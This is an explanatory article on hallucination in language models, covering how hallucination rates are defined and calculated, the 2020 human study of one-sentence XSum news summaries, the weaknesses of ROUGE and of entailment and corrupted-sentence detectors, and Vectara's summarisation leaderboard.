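# Hallucination in language models: summarisation, code generation and retrieval

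## What counts as a hallucination and how the rate is calculated

A language model is a computer program that takes text, such as a question, a document or an instruction, and produces words that plausibly come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and so do many tools that summarise documents, write program code or answer legal questions. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by its source text. Examples include a wrong date in a news summary, an instruction to install software that nobody has published, and a citation in a court brief to a case that no court ever decided.

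In computer vision, "hallucination" once had a favourable sense. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) recount in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* that a program "hallucinated" when it filled in plausible detail in a blurred image. Machine translation researchers then used the word for translations unrelated to the original sentence, and summarisation researchers used it for content in a summary that wasn't in the article. As models became more capable, the meaning widened again to include fluent but false statements. All these senses except the favourable one are still used for text, which is one reason published "hallucination rates" often can't be compared.

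### How a model produces text

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software picks one token, usually a likely one, and adds it to the text. It repeats the computation on the longer text until it picks a token that marks the end.

The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. Further training makes the model behave like an assistant, but it still produces its output one token at a time.

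Suppose a model is given the text "The public library in Marlock opened in", where Marlock is an invented town. Many sentences of this form continue with a year, so the model assigns high probabilities to years, perhaps slightly higher to 1911 than to 1926. Whichever year it produces, the sentence is grammatical and sounds like a guidebook. The model does not look up when the library opened. If the date had appeared often in the training text, the model would probably produce the right year. Otherwise, it is likely to produce some year anyway, unless training has made "I don't know" a likely continuation.

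Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that summarising systems were trained to raise the probability of a human-written summary word by word. This does not necessarily reward agreement with the article, so a model can assign high probability to a summary that contradicts it. The context can also lead a model to a wrong answer when it is able to produce the right one. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, compare this to a trick question. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Similarly, a model can produce an answer that fits the wording of a prompt instead of one that fits the facts.

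### Agreement with the source and agreement with the world

Faithfulness means that an output agrees with the source text the model received, while factuality means that it agrees with real-world facts, whether or not the source does. Ji and colleagues note that some researchers instead measure "factuality" against the source text, which makes it a synonym for faithfulness.

Here is an invented source text: "The public library in Marlock closed on 3 March after a burst pipe flooded the ground floor. The council expects repairs to take six weeks." Three possible summaries follow.

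| Summary | Compared with the source text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "A burst pipe closed Marlock's library, and the council expects six weeks of repairs." | The source supports every part | Faithful |
| "A fire closed Marlock's library on 3 March." | The source gives a different cause | Intrinsic hallucination |
| "A burst pipe closed Marlock's library, which opened in 1911." | The source does not mention an opening year | Extrinsic hallucination |

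An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source text. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. If a summary adds an opening year that the source doesn't give, and the year is correct, the summary is factual but not faithful. If a pipe burst on 2 March but the reporter wrote 3 March, a summary that repeats the reporter's date is faithful but false. Ji and colleagues grant that a correct addition can make a text more informative, but most researchers treat such additions with caution because they can't be checked against the source.

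Papers define intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations differently. For Maynez and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination misuses terms found in the document, while an extrinsic one uses material from outside it. In one of their examples, an article named Sadiq Khan as a likely candidate for mayor of London, and a system's summary called him a "former London mayor". They classed this as intrinsic because both Khan and the office of mayor occur in the article. If an intrinsic error must contradict the source, this one looks extrinsic, because the article doesn't say whether Khan had ever held the office. Huang et al. (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reserve "extrinsic" for content that neither the source nor an outside knowledge base can verify. By that definition, the library's opening year stops being extrinsic once someone finds it in a reference work. A count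 of intrinsic and extrinsic errors therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition the annotators applied.

### Abstention, reasoning models, retrieval and detectors

Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. It prevents errors but also reduces the number of useful answers. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested models' knowledge of people, places and other entities. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave descriptions that agreed with the reference in 38.80% of cases, but the hallucination rate was 30.00% for Llama and 58.67% for Gemma, because Llama abstained far more often. GPT-oss-20B declined 55.93% of the questions, which would limit its usefulness as a reference. How reliably a model abstains on the questions it would otherwise get wrong depends on its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right.

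Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before answering. This helps when the steps lead to the answer, but it helps less with a fact the model never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) expresses the difficulty as a subtraction, in which the share of wrong answers equals the share of questions attempted minus the share answered correctly. If the information in the model limits the share it can answer correctly, and longer reasoning adds no information, then attempting a high share of questions must produce a high share of wrong answers.

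In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection for relevant passages and the model answers from them. The search can miss the right passage, and the model can misread what is found. A detector is an automatic checker, usually another model, that labels an output as supported or hallucinated. Detectors make mistakes, so a hallucination rate based on one is an estimate.

### One set of answers, several rates

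A hallucination rate is the share of outputs that count as hallucinated, and it depends heavily on which outputs are included in the total. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, answers 50 correctly and 40 wrongly, and abstains on 10.

- Wrong answers make up 40% of all questions (40 out of 100).
- They make up 44% of the questions that the model attempted (40 out of 90).
- They make up 80% of the questions that it did not answer correctly (40 out of 50).
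- The net score, right answers minus wrong ones, is +10.

All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. False answers as a share of all questions show how often users get a false answer. As a share of attempted questions, they show how likely an answer is to be false. As a share of questions not answered correctly, they show how often the model guesses rather than abstains when it fails to produce the right answer.

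Papers calculate the rate with different denominators, and several use the same name for the result. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) divides wrong answers by all questions and calls the result the hallucination rate. *KG-Guard* (2026), which covers systems that answer from a database of linked facts, calculates the rate only among the answers given. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) divides by all responses that are not fully correct, namely partly correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of medical assistants, similarly divides the incorrect responses that are not refusals by all incorrect responses. It identifies refusals by searching for typical phrases, so a refusal in unusual words would presumably be counted as a hallucination.

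Real results show how far this can shift a comparison. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives figures for two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The first three columns below are OpenAI's, and the others are calculated from them.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of all | Wrong, of attempted | Wrong, of not right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
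| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 26% | 54% | 33% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 75% | 76% | 99% | −51 |

The hallucination rate of the newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, is about 65% lower than the older model's when calculated over all questions, but less than 30% lower when calculated over only the questions each model attempted. More than half of the newer model's answers are still wrong. Both figures are correct for the same test, so someone promoting or criticising the model could choose the one that suits their argument.

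A change can improve one measure and worsen another. Şenol tested a prompting method in which a model first lists the information it needs, rates its confidence in each item, and abstains if the average falls below a threshold. The test used 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and averaged the results over eleven models. Without the method, the models had to answer every question and got 13.1% wrong. With it, at the strictest threshold, they answered 87.6% of the questions, and wrong answers fell to 8.9% of all questions, a reduction of about a third. Among answered questions, the error rate fell to 10.3%, a reduction of about a fifth. But correct answers also fell, from 86.9% of all questions to about 79%. The models lost roughly two right answers for each wrong one they avoided, so the net score, right answers minus wrong ones, fell from about 74 to 70. The method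 therefore helps only if a wrong answer does at least about twice as much harm as a right answer does good, which is plausible in a hospital but doubtful where little depends on the answer.

Jackson and colleagues use the net score as their main index, with abstention worth zero. They point out that a model that abstained from every question would have come fourth among the 36 models they tested. A low hallucination rate on their definition can also be misleading. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26%, but this is a share of the 84% of questions it didn't answer correctly. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 22% of all the questions and correct answers to 16%.

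### Summaries, sentences and claims

For longer outputs, researchers also have to choose which unit to count. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) give the example of an article about a company that reported revenue of $2.1 billion and missed analysts' expectations. The chief executive blamed the shortfall on supply problems. The first of the two sentences in the model's summary states that the company exceeded expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion, and the second states that the chief executive praised its strong performance despite supply chain challenges. Liu and colleagues split the summary into three claims, of which the revenue figure is true and the other two are false.

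The hallucination rate for this short text is 100% per summary and 100% per sentence, because both sentences contain an error. The rate per claim is 67%, or 50% if we also count the supply chain challenges, which the article supports, as a claim. Liu and colleagues let whoever designs the test decide how to split the text. Under their definition, one false claim makes the whole output count as hallucinated.

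The gap between the error rates per claim, per sentence and per summary depends on how errors cluster. Suppose ten summaries have five sentences each, with two claims per sentence, and five of the 100 claims are false. If each false claim is in a different summary, the rate is 5% per claim, 10% per sentence and 50% per summary. If all five are in one summary, one in each sentence, the first two rates stay the same and the rate per summary drops to 10%. Longer texts are also more likely to contain an error. If every claim has an independent probability *p* of being false, a text with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 5%, that is 40% for ten claims and 87% for forty. A model that writes longer answers can therefore have a higher error rate per answer without being less accurate per claim.

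OpenAI has published error rates per claim and per response for ChatGPT traffic with web browsing on. 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.9% of GPT-4o's, but 22.0% of o3's responses contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 20.6% of GPT-4o's. The per-response rate counts only major errors, so the two measures differ in more than the unit. *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the new model's claims are 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, and its full responses are 18% less likely to contain any error. These are relative reductions, measured on prompts where users had already flagged factual errors, and they don't show how many errors remain.

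### Disagreement over the definition and the word

Researchers also disagree about which statements to count as hallucinations. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that receives the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is asked where Holmes lives. It replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a question-answering researcher might not, because it is true.

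Maynez and colleagues count any passage in a summary that the source document does not support as a hallucination, even if it is true. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses a different broad definition, which covers factual errors, logical contradictions and fabrications without a reliable basis. Liu and colleagues count only claims that are false according to a reference the tester has named in advance, such as a source document or a database. If the reference does not settle whether a claim is true, they count it as unknown. The opening year of the Marlock library is therefore a hallucination for Maynez and colleagues but unknown for Liu and colleagues, at least as long as the news text is the only reference.

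Kim and colleagues restrict the word to confident errors, and their audit found that only 35% of recent papers do the same. They call an answer confident if it does not express uncertainty. They make this distinction because a flat assertion, unlike a wrong answer that begins "I'm not sure, but", does not warn the reader to check it. In the example of 100 questions, if 15 of the 40 wrong answers expressed uncertainty, the count under this definition would fall from 40 to 25, even though the number of correct answers would stay the same.

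That is a fair reason to record hedged errors separately. Used as the only definition, though, confident error would give a hallucination rate of zero to a useless model that hedged every sentence. It also suits summaries less well, because their readers mostly want to know whether the article contains the statement. Counting only statements presented as fact, and checking them against both the source and the world, excludes honest abstentions but still catches confidently invented details. Every rate then needs a note on which check the tester made.

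Some critics object to the word "hallucination". In psychiatry it means a perception without an outside stimulus, and a language model that gets a date wrong has not perceived anything. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a philosophical version of the objection, that a model is indifferent to truth and so cannot be misperceiving it. Researchers also use the term loosely. Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues (2024), in *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP*, examined 103 publications on language processing and found no agreement on the term. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, reached a similar result after searching fourteen databases for definitions.

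"Confabulation" is the usual alternative to "hallucination". In medicine it refers to false accounts that a patient produces to fill gaps in memory, with no intent to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) lists arguments in its favour: it does not imply that a model has senses, and it is kinder to people who live with hallucinations. The same paper notes that others object to it because it is still a psychiatric metaphor applied to a machine. Kim and colleagues use it only for errors that persist however one rephrases the question. "Fabrication" is plainer, and Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred it. It suits an invented court case better than a garbled date, and it can suggest an intention to deceive. Liu and colleagues consider "hallucination" too well established to replace, and ask instead that anyone who reports hallucinations state what they checked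 the output against.

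## One-sentence news summaries: the human study of 2020

Researchers knew before 2020 that summarising systems invented things. *Faithful to the Original* (2017) used the term "fake summaries" and described a method that removed 80% of them in a test on news sentences. But few people had counted the errors by hand, sorted them by kind and checked how many of the additions were true. Maynez and three colleagues at Google did all of this for one-sentence summaries, where the rate per sentence and the rate per summary are the same.

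### The task and the systems

The articles came from XSum, short for "extreme summarization", a collection of 226,711 BBC articles introduced in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018). BBC articles often open with a one-sentence summary, typically written by the reporter. Narayan and colleagues removed this sentence and used it as the reference summary, against which they scored each system's output. The rest of the article, 431 words on average, became the source text.

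Copying from the article works poorly on this task. About 36% of the words in the reference summaries do not occur in the article below them, compared with 17% in a similar collection from CNN. For pairs of adjacent words, the figures are 83% and 54%. Cutting off the first sentence can also remove facts that appear nowhere else in the article, because a reporter who has stated a fact there has little reason to repeat it. For example, the opening sentence of the BBC's *Zac Goldsmith chosen as Conservative London mayoral candidate* gives the year of the election as 2016, but the text below it never mentions the year.

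Maynez and colleagues compared four systems, all trained on the same 204,045 articles and opening sentences:

- PTGen, a network that reads text word by word, can copy words directly from the article.
- TConvS2S processes neighbouring words together and also receives information about the article's topic.
- TranS2S is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and it learned only from XSum.
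- BERTS2S has the same design as TranS2S but started from BERT, a model that had already learned from a large body of general text.

The researchers also trained a version of GPT, an early relative of the models in today's chatbots, but left it out of the human study because it scored badly on automatic metrics.

### How the annotators marked errors

The study used 500 articles, chosen at random from the part of XSum that the systems hadn't seen in training. Each article came with five summaries, one from each system and one from the reporter. Three trained annotators read every summary next to its article, highlighted any words that the article did not support, and labelled each highlighted passage intrinsic or extrinsic. They accepted paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article. If an article mentioned a beach just outside Lisbon, for example, a summary that said the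 beach was in Portugal would presumably pass.

A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common. Under this strict rule, an average of about 77% of summaries across the four systems were hallucinated. Maynez and colleagues also report that 1,869 of the 2,000 system summaries, or 93%, had at least one mark. This figure is presumably higher because a single annotator's mark was enough. The annotators agreed fairly well about individual words, with a kappa between 0.67 and 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

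The table gives shares of the 500 summaries from each source. Some summaries contained both kinds of error, so the first two columns add up to more than the third.

| Source of summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | Extrinsic, but judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGen | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 2.2% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 5.0% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 3.4% |
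| BERTS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 6.6% |
| Reporter | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | not checked |

PTGen had the lowest share of summaries with extrinsic hallucinations and the highest share with intrinsic ones. This makes sense for a system that copies, since it can take the right words from an article and still connect them wrongly. Slightly fewer of PTGen's summaries than BERTS2S's had extrinsic hallucinations, but its unsupported passages were longer. In total, the three annotators marked 12,075 words as extrinsic in PTGen's summaries and 9,302 in BERTS2S's.

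### Most of the additions were false

Maynez and colleagues argued that an extrinsic hallucination is acceptable if it adds background knowledge that is true and makes the summary read better. To find out how often that happened, they asked annotators to check the hallucinated summaries using Wikipedia and Google Search.

Summaries with an extrinsic hallucination rarely passed the check. The share that failed ranged from 90% for BERTS2S to 97% for PTGen, and was 94% for the four systems together. Maynez and colleagues conclude that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong, but the annotators judged whole summaries, not individual additions. The GPT system, for instance, correctly added "2016" to its summary of the Goldsmith article but also invented an MP called Zac Goldwin. Under these rules, one false name makes the whole summary false. A summary also needed three votes to count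 as true. The share of individual additions that were false is therefore probably below 94%, though it would have to be far lower for these additions to count as useful background.

### What the reporters' sentences imply about training data

By the same standard, 76.9% of the reporters' own sentences were hallucinated. Maynez and colleagues presumed these sentences were true and did not fact-check them. A reporter knows the year of the election even if the rest of the article doesn't give it.

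In training on such a pair, the system receives an article with no year in it, and the training procedure raises the probability of "2016". After 200,000 examples of this kind, the system has learned to include details that are missing from the article, but not where to get them, because the reporter's knowledge isn't in the data. The systems added unsupported material about as often as reporters do (63% to 72% of summaries, compared with 73%), but the systems' additions were mostly false.

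Imitation explains intrinsic hallucinations less well. The systems produced them in 17% to 20% of summaries, compared with 7.4% for the reporters, and some of the reporters' cases are hardly errors. For example, if an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, the phrase "President Obama" in its summary counts as an intrinsic hallucination. The systems' higher rate suggests that they often misread the article, which cleaner training data alone would not fix.

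Two similar percentages don't prove that the training data caused the extrinsic errors. Goyal and Durrett (2021) gave better evidence in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*. They used a detector to find unsupported words in XSum's training summaries, then used that information to train systems that made fewer factual errors.

XSum is also an unusually hard case. Maynez and colleagues argue that if systems hallucinate in one-sentence summaries, they must also do so in longer ones, which are harder to produce. That is a reasonable argument that the problem exists elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the 70% rate applies there. Longer news summaries of the time copied much more from the article, which makes errors less likely. *FEQA* (2020) reports that factual errors became more frequent as summary sentences copied less. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating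 the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, tested this by making systems copy less and collecting human judgements of 10,200 summaries. Accuracy generally fell, at a rate that depended partly on the training data.

### Why ROUGE missed the errors

Most researchers at the time scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with the reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words. The score is twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length of the two texts, usually multiplied by 100. Different forms of a word, such as "mayor" and "mayoral", can count as a match.

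The reporter's 16-word sentence about Goldsmith includes "will contest the 2016 London mayoral election for the Conservatives" and ends with "it has been announced". PTGen's 19-word summary begins "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London" and ends with "to elect a new Conservative MP". Goldsmith's first name is Zac, he did not lead UKIP, and he had won only his party's nomination. Yet the two sentences share eight words: Goldsmith, has, been, the, London, mayor, elect and Conservative. The score is 2 × 8 / (16 + 19), or 45.7.

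The table compares it with the summary from BERTS2S and two invented sentences.

| Summary | True? | Words | Shared | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGen's summary | No | 19 | 8 | 45.7 |
| "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election" (BERTS2S) | Yes | 11 | 9 | 66.7 |
| "Tories pick Goldsmith to run for mayor" (invented) | Yes | 7 | 3 | 26.1 |
| The reporter's sentence with "Greens" in place of "Conservatives" (invented) | No | 16 | 15 | 93.8 |

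PTGen's false summary scores well above the true paraphrase about the Tories, and above the 38.4 average for BERTS2S, the best of the systems. ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of adjacent words, gives PTGen's sentence only 6.1, because "has been" is the only pair it shares with the reference. But the sentence about the Greens still scores 86.7 on ROUGE-2. A false claim can differ from a true one by a single word, and a count of matching words gives that word no extra weight.

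ROUGE also compares the summary only with the reporter's sentence, not with the article, so "2016" raises a system's score even though nothing in its source text supports the year. When the reference contains unsupported details, a summary can score higher by hallucinating the same details.

### Checking whether the article supports the summary

Textual entailment is a closer match for the question. One text entails another if a reader of the first would conclude that the second is true. A text can also contradict another or be neutral on it. Entailment roughly corresponds to faithful statements, contradiction to intrinsic hallucinations, and neutrality to extrinsic hallucinations.

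Maynez and colleagues trained a version of BERT to recognise entailment, using a public collection of labelled sentence pairs, then applied it to the articles and summaries. They compared its scores with the annotators' verdicts using a rank correlation, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they match. The entailment scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the verdicts on faithfulness, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for three ROUGE scores and 0.19 for BERTScore, which credits words with similar meanings.

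A correlation of 0.43 is only moderate. The entailment model was trained on single sentences, not whole articles. It found a contradiction in 20% of the reporters' summaries, while the annotators found intrinsic errors in 7.4%. A system could also score well on entailment by copying the article's first sentence, which the article always entails. Maynez and colleagues therefore recommend pairing entailment with a measure such as ROUGE.

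Using entailment to pick one of the four systems' summaries for each article made the output slightly more faithful. Of the chosen summaries, 31.5% were faithful, compared with 26.9% for BERTS2S alone. The average ROUGE-1 score fell from 38.4 to 35.9, so a developer who looked only at ROUGE would have rejected the change.

Another method generates questions from the summary and checks whether the article gives the same answers. The evidence for it conflicts. Maynez and colleagues found almost no correlation with faithfulness (0.04), but *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) reports that the method agreed with human judgements much better than other automatic measures did, on summaries from XSum and from CNN and the Daily Mail. The choice of questions may explain part of the difference. Another model, TConvS2S, produced a summary saying that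 a coal mine had collapsed because of the loss of a coal mine. The generated question was what type of mine had collapsed, and the article gave the answer "coal", which matched the summary.

### A detector trained on corrupted sentences

An entailment model trained on general sentence pairs may not know the mistakes that summarisers make. Human labels for those mistakes are expensive, so Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, manufactured them. Their program took random sentences from CNN and Daily Mail articles. For correct examples, it kept the sentence or paraphrased it by translating it into another language and back. For incorrect examples, it made one of four changes:

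- It replaced a name with another name from the article, so that "coach Guy Luzon" became "coach Bordeaux".
- It replaced a number, so that a debt of $12.6 million became $3.45 million.
- It swapped a pronoun, so that "his estranged wife" became "your estranged wife".
- It added or removed a negation, so that "snow was predicted" became "snow wasn't predicted".

The program also repeated or deleted some words at random, to imitate clumsy machine output. This gave about a million examples, half of them incorrect, and Kryściński and colleagues used them to train a BERT model called FactCC. They tested it on 503 real summary sentences that they had labelled themselves. Their accuracy figure gives the correct and incorrect sentences equal weight as groups, so guessing scores 50%.

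| Detector | CNN and Daily Mail summaries | XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC, trained on corrupted sentences | 72.65% | 54.11% |
| BERT trained on entailment pairs | 51.39% | 59.92% |
| BERT trained on fact-checking data | 52.07% | 55.23% |

Training on corrupted sentences worked well for summaries that stay close to the article. For example, FactCC caught a claim that Angela Moore, a publicist, was at home with "his grandchildren", when the article was describing the musician B.B. King. On XSum, tested with the annotations from Maynez and colleagues, FactCC did barely better than guessing and worse than the plain entailment model. It had trained on article sentences with one flaw added, but XSum summaries often merge facts from distant parts of the article. Kryściński and colleagues also found that most of FactCC's mistakes involved common sense, which a model does not learn from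 simple swaps.

Kryściński and colleagues added the XSum test after their 2019 version, which reported only the CNN and Daily Mail result. *Noisy Self-Knowledge Distillation for Text Summarization* (2020), which cites that earlier version, used FactCC to argue that a new training method made XSum summaries more accurate. This is weak evidence because FactCC performs so close to chance on XSum.

A second version of FactCC highlighted the passages behind its verdict. Paid online workers who saw the highlights checked summaries 21% faster, and agreement between them rose from a kappa of 0.16 to 0.25, both low values. Kryściński and colleagues had already given up on using such workers to label their test data because the workers disagreed too often.

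### What carried over to later models

The four systems were small by current standards, and each had learned to summarise by imitating the opening sentences of BBC articles. Today's chatbots have had much broader training, so 73% to 79% is not an estimate of their error rate when summarising an article.

The share of false additions probably doesn't apply to later models either. BERTS2S and TranS2S had the same design, but BERT's training on general text raised the share of faithful summaries from 20.7% to 26.9% and nearly doubled the share with true additions. Later models have learned from far more text, so more of what they add is likely to be true, though the study doesn't show how much more. Maynez and colleagues excluded the only GPT system in the study from the human evaluation, partly because of its score on ROUGE, a measure that their results then showed to be a poor guide to faithfulness.

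The link between hallucination and training data has held up better. In 2026, Lamba and colleagues still list flawed training data among the main causes of hallucination, although the flaw in XSum matters less to a model trained on many kinds of text. Later researchers kept using the corrupted sentences, and *Benchmarking Llama2, Mistral, Gemma and GPT for Factuality, Toxicity, Bias and Propensity* (2024) turned them into true-or-false questions for much larger models. Goyal and Durrett had already found that simple artificial errors differ from the ones systems make on XSum, so a high score on these questions mainly shows that a model can spot a swapped name or number.

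The case against ROUGE doesn't depend on the age of the model, because the sentence about the Greens would score 93.8 whichever system wrote it.

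## Summaries of long documents by current models

In the 2020 study, three people read every summary next to its article, which is too slow and expensive to repeat for each new model. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval and hallucination-detection software, has instead used a detector to compare well over a hundred models on a public leaderboard. It started the leaderboard in 2023 and switched to a larger and harder set of articles in November 2025.

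### How Vectara calculates the rate

Every model receives the same articles and the same prompt. The prompt requires a concise, factual summary no more than 20% as long as the original, using only the information in the passage, without the model's own knowledge or any inference. If the passage is unreadable or contains too little to summarise, the model should reply with a fixed sentence saying so.

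A detector called HHEM then compares each summary with its article and scores its faithfulness from 0 to 1. Vectara interprets a score near 0 as a likely hallucination and a score near 1 as agreement with the source. Any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated, and a model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that do.

Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports them separately, so a model's rate is lower if it refuses the articles it would have got wrong. In the 12 August 2025 table on Vectara's public code page, *hallucination-leaderboard*, Kimi K2 hallucinated in 1.1% of its summaries but summarised only 89.5% of the articles. If it had also summarised the rest and hallucinated in a tenth of them, its rate would have been 2.0%, and it would have fallen from sixth place to about twenty-fifth. There is no particular reason to think that Kimi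 K2 refused articles because they were hard, since Vectara found that harmless trigger words set off some content filters. The main chart of Vectara's new results includes only models that summarised at least 95% of the articles.

### Why Vectara replaced the short articles

The old test used about 1,000 short documents, mostly from the CNN and Daily Mail collection. By August 2025 hallucination rates ranged from 0.6% to 29.9%, but 25 entries were below 2%. With so few articles, chance alone could produce many of the differences among those 25. If we treat the articles as a random sample, a measured rate *r* from *n* articles has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*). For GPT-4o's rate of 1.5%, with 1,000 articles, the margin is about 0.8 percentage points either way, a range that covers second to thirty-first place in the table. The test could not reliably distinguish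 GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, which scored 1.4%, from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 1.9%.

It isn't clear how many articles the August rates cover. Vectara's description of the method gives the number as 831, which counts only the articles that every model summarised. But GPT-4o's rate of 1.5% can't have come from that total, because 12 hallucinated summaries out of 831 would be 1.4% and 13 would be 1.6%. The description probably dates from an earlier version of the table.

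The new set has 7,731 articles, which cuts the margin of error at a given hallucination rate to about a third. The articles cover ten fields, including law, medicine, finance and sport, and some are as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara classed 3,792 as low complexity and 3,939 as high complexity. Its example of a simple text is a news feature about the writer's panic attacks. Its complex example, from a computer chip's manual, explains how the voltages on a row of pins determine where the chip looks for its start-up software.

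Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model from Google, had the lowest rate at launch, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. Vectara reports the rates of several other models only as "over 10%". The table lists these results beside the August rates for models with matching names.

| Model | August 2025, short articles | November 2025, new articles |
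|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% to 4.9%, depending on the reasoning setting | over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 14.3% (7.7% for a later version) | over 10% |

In August, more than forty entries had lower hallucination rates than Flash-Lite, but in November it ranked first. Its rate hardly changed, while that of gpt-oss-120b at least quadrupled. A low rate on short news stories was evidently a poor predictor of a model's performance on the new set of articles. The change of articles may not fully explain the results, because Vectara also rewrote the prompt. The old prompt told the model to stick to the passage but did not limit length or explicitly ban inference.

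### Longer and more complex articles

Vectara found higher hallucination rates on complex articles than on simple ones. It also sorted the articles into ten groups by length, and the rate generally rose with length. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of articles. A model that hallucinated in 2% of summaries of simple texts and 10% of summaries of complex ones would score about 6% on Vectara's roughly even mix, but a company that used it only for complex texts such as chip manuals should expect 10%.

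Models may process long articles less accurately, but the rule on summary length offers a simpler explanation for the higher error rate. A summary can be up to 20% as long as its article, so a 500-word article allows 100 words and a 20,000-word article allows 4,000. Longer summaries are more likely to contain at least one error, so the rate per summary would rise with article length even if the model processed long articles as accurately as short ones. A rate per sentence or per claim would help to separate the two explanations.

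Summary length also complicates comparisons between models. In August, Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, had a hallucination rate of 3.7%, while Claude Opus 4.1, then one of the strongest models available, had 4.2%. But Qwen's summaries averaged 65 words and Claude's 107. At Qwen's rate of error per word, summaries as long as Claude's would contain a hallucination about 6% of the time, so Claude does better after adjusting for length. A small model could also get a good score by repeating sentences from the article, as with the entailment scores in the 2020 study, and the hallucination rate doesn't penalise dull or useless summaries.

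### Why several reasoning models scored badly

All the models that Vectara named as scoring over 10% were reasoning models, and so was Gemini 3 Pro. Reasoning may make summaries less faithful, but these models also differ from Flash-Lite in many other ways, such as size, developer and training. The August table allows a fairer test because it includes several models with different amounts of reasoning, as well as DeepSeek V3 and R1, the reasoning model built from V3.

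| Models | Rate with less or no reasoning | Rate with more reasoning | Average summary length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal and high settings | 4.9% | 1.4% | 84 and 96 words |
| o4-mini, low and high settings | 6.8% | 5.1% | 82 and 79 words |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with thinking | 4.4% | 4.5% | 98 and 100 words |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental), without and with thinking | 1.3% | 1.8% | 60 and 73 words |
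| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3.9% | 14.3% | 88 and 77 words |

GPT-5 clearly hallucinated less when it reasoned more. Reasoning made no measurable difference to Claude or Gemini, and the drop for o4-mini could be due to chance. Only the DeepSeek pair fits the idea that reasoning increases hallucination, and later versions didn't show that gap. The March 2025 version of V3 had a hallucination rate of 8.0%, and the May 2025 version of R1 had 7.7%. So reasoning doesn't generally make summaries of short news stories less faithful.

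Length explains little of this pattern. R1 wrote shorter summaries than V3 and hallucinated far more often. The later version of R1 wrote summaries 80% longer than the original's but hallucinated about half as often. Length matters more for QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba whose summaries averaged 202 words. It hallucinated in 16.1% of them, compared with 3.0% for Qwen2.5-32B, a model of the same size whose summaries averaged 68 words. At Qwen2.5's rate of error per word, a 202-word summary would contain a hallucination about 9% of the time, so length accounts for a little under half of the gap.

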